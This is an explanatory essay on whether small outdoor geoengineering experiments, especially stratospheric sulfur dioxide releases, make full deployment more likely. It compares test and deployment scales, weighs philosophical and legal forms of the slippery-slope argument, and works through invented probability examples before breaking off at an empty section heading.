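# Do Small Geoengineering Tests Lead to Larger Deployments? The Precedent and Slippery-Slope Argument

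## Small tests, full deployment and the claim that connects them

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate system, either by reflecting sunlight or by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Interest in it has grown as emission cuts have fallen short. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from Britain's national academy of sciences, cites a United Nations estimate that current policies will lead to peak warming of about 3.1 °C this century. Most research on reflecting sunlight has been done only with computer models. A few groups have tested equipment or materials outdoors, usually releasing less material than a single airliner does in flight, and several have met strong opposition.

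In this debate, a small test is an outdoor experiment too small to change climate or weather measurably beyond its site. Deployment is a release intended to change regional or global climate. One objection to small tests is that even a harmless one makes a later, larger release more likely. This is a slippery-slope argument, which is an argument for refusing a first step because it makes a bad later step more likely.

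### Three techniques

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would imitate large volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would carry reflective particles, or more probably sulfur dioxide gas (SO₂), into the stratosphere, which begins about 8 km up near the poles and closer to 20 km up in the tropics. Over roughly a month, the gas would turn into tiny sulfate particles that scatter some sunlight back to space. These stay aloft for a year or two, long enough for winds to spread them across a hemisphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put 15 to 18 million tonnes of SO₂ into the stratosphere, and the Earth's surface cooled by around 0.3 °C for a few years. To maintain the cooling, aircraft would have to inject fresh material every year. At high injection rates, each extra tonne would cool less, because the particles grow larger, scatter light poorly and fall out sooner.

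Marine cloud brightening would work much lower in the atmosphere. Ships would spray very fine sea-salt particles into roughly the lowest kilometer of air, where low clouds form over the ocean. Water condenses on the salt, giving the cloud more and smaller droplets, which reflect more sunlight. Ship exhaust already does this unintentionally, leaving bright streaks visible in satellite images. The salt stays in the air for days at most, so the sprayers would have to run almost continuously. The Royal Society estimates that 1 °C of global cooling might take about 27,000 of them working around the clock. The physics is also less certain than for the stratosphere. Extra particles can darken a cloud in some conditions, and by late 2025 no field experiment had shown that sprayed salt made a cloud brighter.

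Ocean iron fertilization belongs to the other branch of geoengineering, the removal of carbon dioxide. In large stretches of ocean, especially around Antarctica, surface water has plenty of nitrogen and phosphorus but too little iron for plankton to use them. A ship would add iron, the plankton would bloom and take up carbon as they grew, and some of their remains would sink. Carbon that reaches deep water can stay out of contact with the air for a century or more, but carbon that animals and bacteria recycle near the surface soon returns to the air. The main scientific doubt about the technique is how much of the carbon would reach deep water.

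### From milligrams to millions of tonnes

The difference in scale between a test and a deployment is easiest to measure for stratospheric injection, because researchers have published the masses of material they are considering releasing.

The smallest tests release nothing into the air. The University of Cambridge's *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Materials* project uses milligrams of material in contained experiments. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* describes one such test, in which a balloon lifts a box of mineral dust to between 15 and 22 km, the box stays open for up to a few weeks, and the dust returns to the laboratory.

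The next kind of test, the process test, releases a small amount of material to see how it behaves. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) gives roughly 1 kilogram as an example. The Keutsch Group at Harvard University planned to release less than 2 kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, in SCoPEx, an experiment it later abandoned. A British balloon project released 400 grams of SO₂ in 2022.

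Reflective, an organization that promotes research on sunlight reflection, proposes plume tests in which an aircraft releases about 10 tonnes of SO₂, and a second aircraft and balloons follow the plume for two to four weeks. It wants at least two field seasons with one or two releases in each, so the smallest program would use 20 to 40 tonnes. One release is less than 2% of the SO₂ that the world's aircraft emit in a day, and Reflective estimates that it would change temperature by no more than a hundred-thousandth of a degree.

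A much larger experiment, Reflective's *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment*, would put about 25,000 tonnes of SO₂ into one hemisphere over a season, at around 250 tonnes a day. Satellites could follow the particles for many months, but the climate would not respond, since the 2024 Ruang eruption released about 300,000 tonnes without any measurable climatic effect. "Subscale deployment" is a fair name for an experiment of this size because the aircraft, storage and ground equipment come close to what deployment itself would require. Reflective also concedes that a decision to go ahead "would likely indicate that deployment is under serious consideration."

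The Royal Society estimates that 1 °C of cooling would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of SO₂ a year. Lee (2025), comparing climate models, reports about 0.1 °C of cooling for each million tonnes a year, which implies about 10 million tonnes for 1 °C. Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty* argues that the models agree partly by luck, because their errors cancel, and widens the estimate to between 0.07 and 0.17 °C, or 6 to 14 million tonnes a year for 1 °C.

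With round numbers, the rungs compare as follows.

| Rung | Material | Multiple of the rung below |
|---|---|---|
| Contained exposure | 1 milligram, none released | – |
| Process test | 1 kilogram | 1,000,000 |
| Plume test | 10 tonnes per release | 10,000 |
| Season-long experiment | 25,000 tonnes | 2,500 |
| Cooling of 1 °C | 10 million tonnes every year | 400 |

A one-kilogram test is thus ten billion times smaller than a year of large-scale deployment, and a planeload is a million times smaller. But each step up in size is a smaller multiple than the one before, and the last step is smaller still because a deployment would probably not start at full size. Reflective's scientific advisers thought in 2024 that it would take at least a decade, if not two, to reach 0.5 °C of cooling, which requires 5 million tonnes a year. If releases grew evenly to that level over twenty years, the first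 year would use about 250,000 tonnes, only ten times the 25,000 tonnes of the season-long experiment. Size is therefore a strong argument in defence of the one-kilogram test but a very weak one for the season-long experiment.

However, the amount of material released is a poor guide to a test's political effect. Releasing a material outdoors for the first time may matter more than releasing larger amounts later. Talati describes outdoor experiments as flash points because they give people something tangible to respond to in an otherwise theoretical field. The amount released also does not always reflect the purpose. The start-up Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" for its balloon releases, which makes their purpose closer to deployment, but the quantities are those of a test. Poulin records in *Experiments, Entrepreneurship, and Community Pushback* that the company had released only about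 0.1 tons of SO₂ in total when it answered a United States government inquiry in 2025.

### The claim and its two halves

The slippery-slope argument is that carrying out a small test makes full deployment more likely than it would have been without the test. This could be true in two ways, and each needs different evidence.

First, the test may make the same actor's next step easier. After a test like Reflective's plume test, a team might have an aircraft fitted to carry and release SO₂, approvals from regulators in several countries, and local offices whose staff know the nearby communities. The team would already have these when it applied for a second test. It could also cite the first permission as a precedent, meaning an earlier permission used as a reason to permit a similar or slightly larger case. And a program with staff and a budget may acquire institutional momentum, the tendency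 to continue toward use whether or not anyone has answered the objections to it.

Second, the test may draw in other actors. A rival government may not want to be left behind, or a company may see that the public tolerated the first release. Smith (2025), in *Field Experiments*, imagines Chile and New Zealand announcing a joint plume test. Smith thinks many states at middle and low latitudes may want to join, and that the experiments may then grow larger and spread to more places. Smith raises this possibility even though he favors field experiments and denies that they commit humanity to anything. The scenario leaves open whether the newcomers would push the work forward or slow it down, since partners can also insist on limits.

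The second half matters more for sunlight reflection than for most technologies because deployment might need only one willing actor. Economists use the term "free driver" for an actor who can cheaply impose a climate intervention on everyone, the reverse of a free rider, who benefits from what others pay for. Even if the original team stopped after one flight, a free driver could have learned from it how to begin.

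Two further terms describe how early steps can shape later ones. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on early, possibly small, events. If the first plume tests all used SO₂, for instance, the measurements, aircraft and permits would suit SO₂, and a better particle discovered afterwards would start at a disadvantage. Lock-in means that a technology has become so entrenched that it is very hard to abandon. Path dependence can lead to lock-in, but an early failure or scandal can also steer a field away from use. Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, treats lock-in as one of several types of slope and complains that researchers have seldom studied how the slide would happen.

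Stratospheric injection has a physical form of lock-in as well as the usual commercial and political ones. Termination shock is the rapid warming that would follow if a large deployment stopped suddenly while greenhouse gas levels remained high. More than half of the warming masked by the particles would probably return within ten years. A ten-tonne test masks no warming, so it does not create this physical lock-in.

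### Worries that are easy to confuse with it

Conversable Economist's *Is geoengineering research objectionable* (2021) sums up the usual complaint about small experiments: there is probably nothing wrong with this one, but larger ones may follow, and meanwhile people may lose interest in cutting emissions. The last point is a separate worry, moral hazard, which here means the danger that research into geoengineering weakens emission cuts because people come to expect a cheap fix. Research could have this effect even if nobody ever deployed geoengineering, and a test could lead to deployment even if emission cuts continued at full strength.

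The term "slippery slope" can refer to more than one claim. Stelzer, of the Research Institute for Sustainability in Potsdam, analyzes both a slope from research toward deployment and a "less mitigation slippery slope", and a survey or speech that mentions "the slippery slope" may refer to either. Evidence that news of geoengineering makes people care less, or more, about emissions is relevant to moral hazard, but not directly to whether one release leads to a bigger one.

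The separate worry that a test will itself do harm is weak for the tests proposed so far. Even *Is geoengineering research going outdoors?*, published by Geoengineering Monitor, a website critical of the field, accepts that SCoPEx and similar experiments "most likely do not pose significant risks for environment and society." The Royal Society likewise finds the environmental effects of field experiments to date negligible. The slippery-slope argument starts from the premise that the test is harmless, so a research team that proves its two kilograms of chalk harmless has not answered it.

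### The difference a test makes

Everything then turns on one quantity. Choose a future date, and write P for the chance of deployment by that date:

Difference made by the test = P(deployment if the test goes ahead) − P(deployment if it does not)

Both terms describe the same world, with the same warming, governments and computer models, except for the test and whatever follows from it. The subtraction separates the test's effect from the overall chance of deployment. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of deployment by 2100 is 30% with the test and 29% without it. Deployment is a serious prospect, but the test has added only one percentage point. Now suppose the chance is 3% with the test and 1% without it. Deployment is still unlikely, but the test has tripled its chance and added two percentage points, twice as much as in the first case.

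Two common arguments therefore fail. Defenders of tests point out that most lead nowhere, but this shows only that the first term is small, and the difference can still be large. Critics point out that the countries running tests are also the most likely to deploy, but the tests may not be the reason, since a run of lethal heatwaves could push the same government toward both. The effect of a test also depends on the date by which deployment is counted. A test that brings an otherwise certain deployment forward from 2070 to 2050 makes no difference to whether it has happened by 2100, but a very large difference to whether it has happened by 2060.

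Some versions of the argument rely on a much stronger claim than that a test changes the chance of deployment. The Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?* examines one whose first premise is that if we research SAI, "it will lead to deployment." That premise is false if research ends without deployment. The weaker claim could still be true in that case, and it is all a critic needs, provided the change is large enough to matter compared with what we would learn from the test.

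A small test can also make deployment less likely. Reflective describes its program as a series of phases, each of which must meet defined criteria before the next begins. The decision points between phases, where a project must win new approval before it grows, are called stage gates. If the planeload releases show that sulfate cools less than the models predict, the 25,000-tonne experiment may not go forward. In that case, the small test would have reduced the chance of deployment. Nobody knows the result beforehand, so a regulator deciding on the test needs to consider the average change in the probability of deployment across the possible results, weighted by how likely each result is and how readily the people in charge would act on bad news.

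If a test makes deployment more likely, whether that is a reason to refuse the test depends on how much good or harm deployment would do. The Royal Society concludes that a well-informed, globally coordinated deployment could ease many effects of climate change, and that a careless one could make regional changes worse. Someone who expects coordinated deployment may count the higher chance of it in the test's favor. But if they expect a single government to act alone and put one hemisphere's rainfall at risk, even one extra percentage point could outweigh anything researchers would learn from releasing a planeload of sulfur dioxide.

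## The argument in its different forms, and whether each is sound

### Why critics expect momentum

The argument is about as old as the ethics of geoengineering. In *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change*, Jamieson (1996) warned that research often slides into development without anyone clearly deciding that it should. One reason he gave is a cultural imperative that "if something can be done it should be done", which makes opponents of a new technology look like Luddites. The other, drawn from medicine, is that a research program creates a community of researchers who then act as an interest group for the technology they study. Because they are also the experts and often promise a rosy future, decision-makers find it hard to turn down their recommendations.

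Jamieson still supported research, without enthusiasm and only if ethical review accompanied it at every stage, because he thought deployment might one day be the lesser of two evils. He set conditions for deployment, including that its consequences be predictable and that it violate no important ethical principle, and concluded that no project yet met them. Jamieson (2022) has since written, on the website of a campaign against the use of solar geoengineering, that he does not think anyone has adequately addressed the issues he raised.

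*Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (Gardiner, 2010) uses the phrase "institutional momentum". Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, had proposed that research continue while scientists observed a moratorium on testing and deployment. Gardiner doubted that anyone could keep research separate from testing and deployment. Big projects, once started, tend to get finished, partly because people like to justify money they have already spent and partly because a project creates institutions whose mission is to promote it. The best time to stop one may therefore be before it has a budget and staff.

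The point about money is a weak objection to a small test today. *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering* (Clark, 2023) reports that worldwide funding for the field was just over $100 million between 2008 and 2021. Governments fairly often write off larger sums.

In *Ethical Anxieties About Geoengineering*, Hamilton (2011) focused on lobbying. He expected researchers, investors and perhaps regulators to form a constituency that would exaggerate the benefits of geoengineering and play down its risks. His counterexample was carbon capture and storage, which takes carbon dioxide from power-station exhaust and buries it. It had a powerful lobby and substantial public funding. In 2009 the US Department of Energy announced $2.4 billion for it, and Australia promised a similar number of Australian dollars. But by late 2011 the companies or governments behind large projects in Scotland, the Netherlands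 and Australia had dropped them. Hamilton concluded that a slide toward stratospheric injection would depend on research finding no obstacle too serious for its more open-minded supporters to ignore.

The carbon capture projects offer limited reassurance about stratospheric injection, because they ran into high costs, technical trouble and, in the Dutch case, local opposition. Stratospheric injection looks cheap, at around $30 billion a year in estimates that Clark cites, so cost is much less likely to stop it. The obstacle would have to be its risks, which a lobby can dispute more easily than costs.

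Lin (2016), in *The Missing Pieces of Geoengineering Research Governance*, described the argument in terms of lock-in. Social lock-in comes from investments and careers that give people an interest in continuing. Cognitive lock-in occurs when attention to one response to climate change, such as stratospheric particles, leads people to overlook others. Lin quotes a 2011 report, from an initiative the Royal Society helped run, warning that "very basic and safe research" could be a first step onto a slippery slope. David Keith, a leading advocate of field experiments, had conceded that institutional lock-in was a "strong argument" against experiments that carry little risk.

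Lin calls these concerns systemic because they arise from the whole research effort, not from any one experiment. This weakens the case for refusing a particular test. If momentum comes from many projects together, any small test after the first adds very little to it.

### Callies's two versions

In a 2019 article for the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment, the philosopher Daniel Callies distinguishes a modest version of the argument from a decisive one. Both start from the premise that research on stratospheric injection will lead to deployment. The modest version adds that we have serious moral reasons not to deploy, while the decisive version adds that our moral reasons not to deploy outweigh all the reasons in favor. The conclusion of both is that we ought not to do the research.

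Callies accepts that there are serious reasons against deployment, such as harmful side effects, hubris and a lack of respect for nature. But the modest conclusion does not follow from them, because people often have serious reasons both for and against a choice, and the reasons for it may be stronger.

In the decisive version the conclusion follows from the premises, so Callies disputes the premises. He argues that research need not lead to deployment, since most experimental drugs never reach development and South Africa dismantled a nuclear bomb it had already built. He thinks we have decisive reasons against deploying now, when we know so little about the effects. But to have decisive reasons against ever deploying, we would need to weigh all the reasons in future circumstances that we cannot yet foresee. Callies notes the irony that more research may be the only way to find out whether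 the effects count against deployment.

Callies's examples count only against the claim that research always leads to deployment. He thinks research could gather momentum, and he recommends safeguards for that reason. His other objection, that deployment might turn out to be justified, is stronger. To answer it, a critic needs to show only that the extra deployments a test causes would do more harm, on average, than the knowledge from the test is worth, not that every deployment would be wrong.

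The repaired argument is sound in form and no longer needs "will" or "never". But it now depends on how far the test raises the chance of deployment and how bad the additional deployments would be, and nobody has measured either.

### Andow's precautionary reply

Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, tries to defend the argument without those measurements. He asks why anyone would talk of slopes at all. LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, observes that people who use these arguments accept the first step as harmless enough in itself and fear only that we will not stop there. But someone who knows that an act will cause a disaster can object to the act directly. Nobody makes a slippery-slope argument against dropping a Ming vase, in an example Andow takes from LaFollette, because dropping it breaks it. Andow answers that critics speak of a slope when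 they cannot predict what will happen but think the danger is real enough to act on.

Andow also redefines momentum. Jamieson wrote that technologies often seem to move "inexorably" toward deployment, which Andow finds hard to take literally. On his reading, the worry is that moral objections will have too little influence on the process leading from research to a decision on deployment. Deployment might be unlikely overall, but an unanswered moral objection would not stop it.

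Two governments can be equally likely to deploy geoengineering but differ in how likely they are to deploy it when it would be harmful. Suppose, using invented figures, that research is equally likely to find that deployment would be safe or harmful. One government deploys in 38% of cases after a finding of safety and 2% after a finding of harm. Another deploys in 20% of cases whatever the finding. Both have a 20% chance of deploying, but the chance of a harmful deployment is 1% with the first and 10% with the second. A test could therefore do damage without changing the overall chance of deployment, if it gave influential people a reason to disregard bad results. It could also raise the overall chance while making harmful deployment less likely, if it improved the evidence and governments acted on it.

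Andow argues that a serious, unregulated research program poses a credible threat of acquiring this kind of momentum, with catastrophic results. A credible threat of catastrophe calls for precautions, Andow reasons, so nobody should set up such a program unless regulation can keep the momentum in check.

This requires much less evidence than Callies demands. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported "low agreement" on whether research and outdoor experiments would create a slippery slope. Andow objects that the panel should have assessed whether the threat was credible. Experts who disagree about whether a slippery slope exists might still agree that one is possible.

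In his paper, he does not claim that the threat is credible, and he declines to defend either the argument or the precautionary principle behind it. He adds that the answer will depend a lot on the kind of research. His premise concerns a serious program with no regulation, which is very different from a single one-kilogram release under a permit.

A harder problem is that the same precaution also counts against forgoing research. Severe warming with no well-studied way to reduce it is a credible threat of catastrophe too, as is the danger, which Lin takes seriously, that a desperate government will turn to an untested technique. Lin also notes that lawyers could read the precautionary principle as either encouraging or discouraging geoengineering research. Supporters and opponents of research could equally easily quote its best-known wording, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that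 a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage.

Andow could reply that these threats are not equally credible. One small test will do little to make an emergency deployment safer, and Lin doubts that even a full program would remove the largest uncertainties; it might instead create a false sense of security. This reply is reasonable, but it compares the sizes of two dangers, and precaution was supposed to give guidance without that comparison.

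The condition in Andow's conclusion still holds. If regulators could reliably stop a program after bad news, their oversight would reduce the danger of momentum while still letting the world learn from small tests. Precaution therefore supports permitting the tests under such regulation more than it supports banning them. Without such regulation, precaution gives reasons both for and against the tests, and a regulator still has to weigh the dangers.

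### Precedent and the missing line

The arguments so far concern causes such as money, lobbying and habit. A slippery slope can also arise from the reasons people give for their decisions. Govier, in *The Famous, or Infamous, Slippery Slope*, illustrates the general pattern with assisted suicide. Opponents fear that a law allowing it, however acceptable it looks, would end in the legalization of murder. In the precedent form of the argument, the duty to treat like cases alike leads us from one decision to the next.

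Stancu (2026) writes in *Where do slippery slopes live* that slippery-slope arguments still have no agreed definition, and recalls that the logician Douglas Walton sorted them into four kinds in 1992. These rest on precedent, on causal mechanisms, on vague concepts, or on a mixture of these. The argument about the size of tests combines precedent and vagueness. A regulator that has allowed 1 kilogram of sulfur dioxide can hardly refuse 2, because nothing important changes between them, and the same holds for 4 kilograms and then for 8. Thirty-three doublings turn 1 kilogram into about 8.6 million tonnes, which is within the Royal Society's range for cooling the Earth by 1 °C.

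This argument is logically unsound. Each doubling changes little, but after thirty-three doublings, the reasons that made the original request easy to grant no longer apply. A harmless amount and a dangerous one are still different, even if there is no sharp boundary between them.

The precedent a small test sets depends more on the regulator's stated reason for allowing it than on how many kilograms it releases. If the regulator allows the first test because the effects are negligible, the precedent can be narrow, since that reason weakens as releases grow and cannot justify deployment, which is meant to have an effect. The precedent can be very wide if the regulator allows the same test because the world urgently needs to know whether the cooling would work. That reason applies with more force to a bigger test, which would reveal more.

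People also follow bad reasoning, and Andow suggests in a footnote that the main reason to worry about a logical slope is that people will make the inferences. The precedent form then becomes a causal claim about how regulators, courts and the public behave, and it needs the same sort of evidence as any other such claim. This may be why logicians disagree so sharply about slippery-slope arguments. *A Logical Analysis of Slippery Slope Arguments* finds that they are fallacious. According to van der Burg's review of his book, Walton thought they were rarely outright fallacies and became so only when someone pushed them too hard. They fail as proofs but can be good or bad forecasts, depending on the evidence.

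The usual defense against the precedent form of the argument is a bright line, a limit clear enough that everyone can tell which side a proposal is on. In 2013 Keith and the legal scholar Edward Parson proposed two thresholds. Experiments below the lower one could go ahead under ordinary safety and transparency rules, and a moratorium would cover everything above the higher one. Lin complains that they sidestepped the experiments between the two.

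A regulator can answer the precedent form of the argument by setting a limit before granting the first permit. If the permit states that limit, the next applicant cannot cite it in support of anything larger. The limit is easier to maintain if it falls where something observable changes, such as when material leaves a sealed container or when a release would measurably alter the weather. An arbitrary limit, like a speed limit, can also hold if the people who want to exceed it cannot change it. The limit also has to apply to the total across projects, since a thousand releases of 10 tonnes add up to 10,000 tonnes. Lin warns that rules applied to each project separately overlook cumulative effects.

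Even a good line does not answer the causal form of the argument, because a lobby can campaign to move it. Lines also get harder to draw as the experiments grow. Lin notes that a large field experiment is difficult to tell apart from deployment, so even if a limit works well between 1 kilogram and 10 tonnes, a similar one may not be possible at larger scales, where it would matter most.

### The same governments on both sides

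Both forms of the argument depend on assumptions about how governments and companies will behave, and Clark finds that each side changes its assumptions partway through its case. Defenders of research often start from rich countries' failure to cut emissions fast enough, then assume that the same countries, given a cheap way to cool the planet, will use it responsibly and keep cutting emissions. Critics make the opposite switch. Clark's example is a 2022 letter by more than 60 academics calling for an agreement not to use solar geoengineering. The letter describes the world order as "unfit" to reach fair agreements on controlling deployment, yet calls the decarbonization of whole economies "feasible".

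Clark proposes that everyone consistently assume that powerful actors will keep pursuing what they see as their own interests. In Clark's view, anyone who thinks the technology will make those actors behave worse than before holds a "special pessimism" about it and must justify that view.

This demand is awkward for both sides when applied to small tests. A critic who expects governments to ignore evidence that deployment is harmful should not expect them to respect a ban on tests, or to wait for test results before deploying. If governments are that reckless, deployment is more likely whether or not the test takes place. Defenders who rely on stage gates must explain why governments that have repeatedly missed emissions targets would halt a cheap technology on the advice of a review panel.

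Clark then compares two futures. If scientists give up research, emission cuts remain too slow, and nothing can soften the worst effects in the short term. If research continues, the cuts come even more slowly and rich countries choose the global temperature that suits them, but future governments can limit some of the damage. Clark does not choose between these futures, but argues that research may be worth doing even if it encourages wrongdoing.

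However, the future without research contains no deployment at all, which fits poorly with Clark's own assumption that powerful actors serve their own interests. Such actors might well deploy a version that nobody has studied. Clark allows that events could unfold in other ways, and this possibility matters a great deal to the argument about tests because deployment would then happen without tests leading to it.

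### What a chain of steps is worth

Critics of slippery-slope arguments often point out that a long chain of events is unlikely even when each link is likely. Suppose a team has carried out a one-kilogram test. Full deployment would still require perhaps five more steps: a plume test of 10 tonnes, a season-long experiment, a decision to build a fleet of aircraft, a first year of deployment, and growth to 1 °C of cooling. Give each step a 70% chance once the one before it has happened. This figure, like all those that follow, is invented. The chance of all five is

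0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

So a slope on which every step is more likely than not still ends in full deployment only about one time in six.

This calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. But the same governments, warming and lobbies would influence all five steps. Suppose governments are equally likely to be keen on deployment or wary of it, and each step has a 95% chance if they are keen and a 45% chance if they are wary. Each step still has a 70% chance on average. But the chance of all five is now 77% with keen governments and 2% with wary ones, which averages to 40%, more than double the figure without correlation.

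It also produces what looks just like momentum. An outside observer would give the first step a 70% chance. After four steps had succeeded, the same observer should give the fifth a 93% chance, because wary governments would probably have stopped by then. Yet no step in this example has caused another, and the successes are only evidence that the governments were keen from the start.

To find the effect of the one-kilogram test, we need the chance of deployment if a regulator refuses the test. The field might still reach the same point, for example through a test in another country or by skipping the small test. Suppose the chance of this is 60%. The chance might be 95% when governments are keen and 25% when they are wary, which again averages to 60%.

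| Invented case | Deployment with the test | Deployment without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 17% | 10% | 7 points |
| Keen or wary governments, unaffected by the test | 40% | 37% | 3 points |
| The test raises the chance of keen governments from 40% to 50% | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

From the top row to the middle row, the probability of deployment more than doubles, but the effect of the test falls by more than half. Nearly all the deployments in the middle row happen under keen governments, which find another route when a regulator refuses the test. The refusal mostly stops wary governments, which would probably have stopped without it.

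The bottom row has the same 40% chance of deployment as the middle one, but the test accounts for about a quarter of that chance because it changes what governments want. Showing only that tests, programs and deployments tend to follow one another gives no reason to think the bottom row is more accurate than the middle one. A critic also has to explain how releasing a kilogram of sulfur dioxide could make a wary government keen.

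## How one test could make the next more likely, or less

A small test releases too little material to change the climate, so it could change a government's plans only by changing what people can afford, what they believe or who has influence. Tang lists five ways this might happen. Early research can cut costs and leave sponsors reluctant to waste what they have spent. It can also make the technology seem normal and legitimate, shift power toward its supporters, set off hype, or bring deployment closer through a series of small development steps. Tang concedes that these feedback loops may look unlikely now, but thinks the future is too uncertain to dismiss them.

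The American legal scholar Volokh had drawn up a similar list for laws and court rulings in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He says a slope exists wherever a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. He argues that slopes would be rare if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time and simply preferred whatever was closest to their ideal policy, because an unpopular policy would stay unpopular whatever came before it. His mechanisms depend on the ways real voters differ from this. He adds that a first step can also make the second less likely, for example by energizing its opponents.

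### Cheaper equipment and money already spent

A first step can lead to a second without changing anyone's principles. In one of Volokh's examples, a city considers putting video cameras on its street lamps. One fifth of voters want no cameras, one fifth want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive, and three fifths want the full system. But 30% of those who like cameras in principle think they cost too much. If someone proposed the full system at the start, it would win only 42%. Basic cameras win 56%, because people who want the full system will settle for them. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the cost objection disappears and the full system passes with 60%. The voters who wanted only basic cameras have helped bring about a system they opposed.

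An aircraft fitted to release 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide could make the next test cheaper, but one converted jet would save almost nothing on the cost of a full deployment. A 25,000-tonne experiment would save much more, because a deployment could reuse much of the equipment.

Volokh also considers the effort it takes to learn to do something properly. Some voters oppose school vouchers only because they expect the government to run them badly. A limited trial that works may win these voters over to a broad program, while one that fails completely may make them more skeptical. A geoengineering test could likewise make the next one more or less likely. If the nozzles clog or the particles clump together, the next sponsor will expect higher costs and a longer wait.

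Tang groups falling costs with sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue with something because one has already paid for it. Sunk costs influence only the people who spent the money, but falling costs can help anyone who copies the equipment, including a rival government. A sponsor can overcome its own bias and cut the budget, but others can still use any design it has published.

The choice of equipment therefore affects how much one step makes the next more likely. Volokh suggests the city could buy cameras that don't work with face recognition. Similarly, researchers could use a balloon that lifts only a kilogram to study how particles behave, which would do little to make a fleet of aircraft cheaper.

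### When permission looks like approval

Most people have no time to study subjects like aerosol physics, and Volokh thinks they often, and reasonably, treat a law's existence as evidence that the judgment behind it is sound. In a survey he cites, support for racial preferences in US federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when interviewers told people that Congress had enacted them. A research permit carries much less authority than an act of Congress, so its effect on public opinion would probably be smaller.

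Volokh expects this effect to be strongest when people have no firm views, the subject seems to need experts, and the public trusts whoever is deciding. Stratospheric injection fits the first two conditions well. *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* (McKinnon, 2019) cites a 2010 survey in which only 8% of the public could correctly define "geoengineering", though it notes that awareness has since grown. Trust is less certain, and where people suspect that officials serve the industry they regulate, a permit may make the test look worse.

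Repeated tests without visible harm would make further tests seem more normal. McKinnon, a political theorist, points to status quo bias, people's preference for whatever already exists, and expects a "new normal" to form quickly around any research program. She imagines a generation that grows up during a deployment and never misses the blue skies its parents knew. However, her example assumes a deployment, and a small test doesn't change how the sky looks.

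Refusing a test can also influence people's attitudes, making later tests less likely. Volokh describes someone who knows nothing about peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, but infers that it is probably dangerous because it is illegal. If one country bans outdoor tests, people elsewhere may likewise conclude that something is wrong with such tests. A public fight over a test can also keep it from seeming normal, even if the test goes ahead.

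Comparing people who heard about a test with similar people who did not is a better way to tell whether tests normalize deployment than tracking public support over time. Support could also grow because of a few very hot summers.

### Who gains influence

Jamieson's fear that researchers would become an interest group is an example of a shift in power. Volokh shows how such a shift can occur even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a country legalizes marijuana sales but bans advertising. The legal trade soon supports a multi-billion-dollar industry, whose owners and employees have the money and the motive to lobby for the right to advertise. In another example, support for a handgun ban rises from 47.5% to 53% only because gun owners, most of whom oppose the ban, fall from 50% to 40% of voters.

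A small test is more likely to shift power through expertise than through elections, because it employs too few people to affect a vote. The few scientists and engineers who have carried out a release are obvious advisers for the next one, and their careers may benefit if it goes ahead. Firms with a stake in deployment, or a government office with permanent staff, would be much more powerful. McKinnon adds that one country's program gives others a reason to speed up their own, and compares this to the nuclear arms race.

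*Climate geoengineering* (Cairns, 2014) reviews research on how technologies become hard to abandon. One cause is expensive infrastructure, such as plants that would pull carbon dioxide from the air, which the owners want to keep running, whereas a balloon flight leaves no comparable infrastructure behind.

Opponents can also gain power from a test. A proposed flight gives scattered critics a common target and a date to work toward, and the coalition they build may last after the flight is canceled. The next team would then face better-organized opposition. An observer would need to follow each side's budgets, advisory posts and lobbying to tell which side a test has strengthened.

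### Hype and disappointment

Hype begins when someone promises more than the evidence supports. Publicity attracts money, which pays for more people and announcements, and these attract more publicity. A field test lends itself to hype because it is easier to interest a newspaper or an investor with a photograph of a plume than with a graph from a climate model.

But hype also makes disappointment more likely. The first plume test might show only that particles grow about as fast as the models predict. Scientists would find that useful, but an investor who had expected a product within five years might withdraw funding.

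Talati describes a field with growing funding, press coverage, misinformation and public distrust. Visible experiments have met strong pushback, and some have been cancelled, while similar work has continued less visibly. This suggests that hype can start without a successful outdoor test. A critic who blames a test for new funding would have to show that the money came after the test and that the funders were responding to it, not to a heatwave or a missed emissions target.

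The closest mechanism on Volokh's list is political momentum, in which a group that wins one vote can more easily persuade legislators to give it the next. He suggests making the first step part of a compromise so that neither side looks like the clear winner. Setting a limit on larger tests before granting the first permit could also do this.

### One small step at a time

Development can also advance because people pay little attention to each step. Volokh argues that voters sensibly save their effort for big questions and defer to experts on small ones, and that people who fight every minor change risk looking like extremists. Journalists are also less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step than the first.

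Outdoor experiments on reflecting sunlight have so far not fit this pattern well. According to *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Harvard's planned balloon flight was the sixth outdoor experiment of its kind, yet opponents were determined to stop it. Their warnings about a slippery slope may help explain why, because people who believe that small steps lead to large ones no longer treat a small step as minor.

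A long series of steps also gives opponents more chances to win. Volokh notes that raising a tax from 20% to 40% in one political fight might be easier than winning ten fights over two-point increases. A program that needs a new permit for every flight has the same problem, and a single loss might end it.

In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman argue that people in law, ethics and public policy usually have to justify what they do, so a slippery slope is first of all a series of arguments in which one leads to the next. If they are right, each permit application should cite the previous approval as a justification. If the slide instead happens through the voter apathy Volokh describes, no argument is needed, and the signs would be fewer objections, shorter reviews and less news coverage as the releases grew.

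### A slope is not yet lock-in

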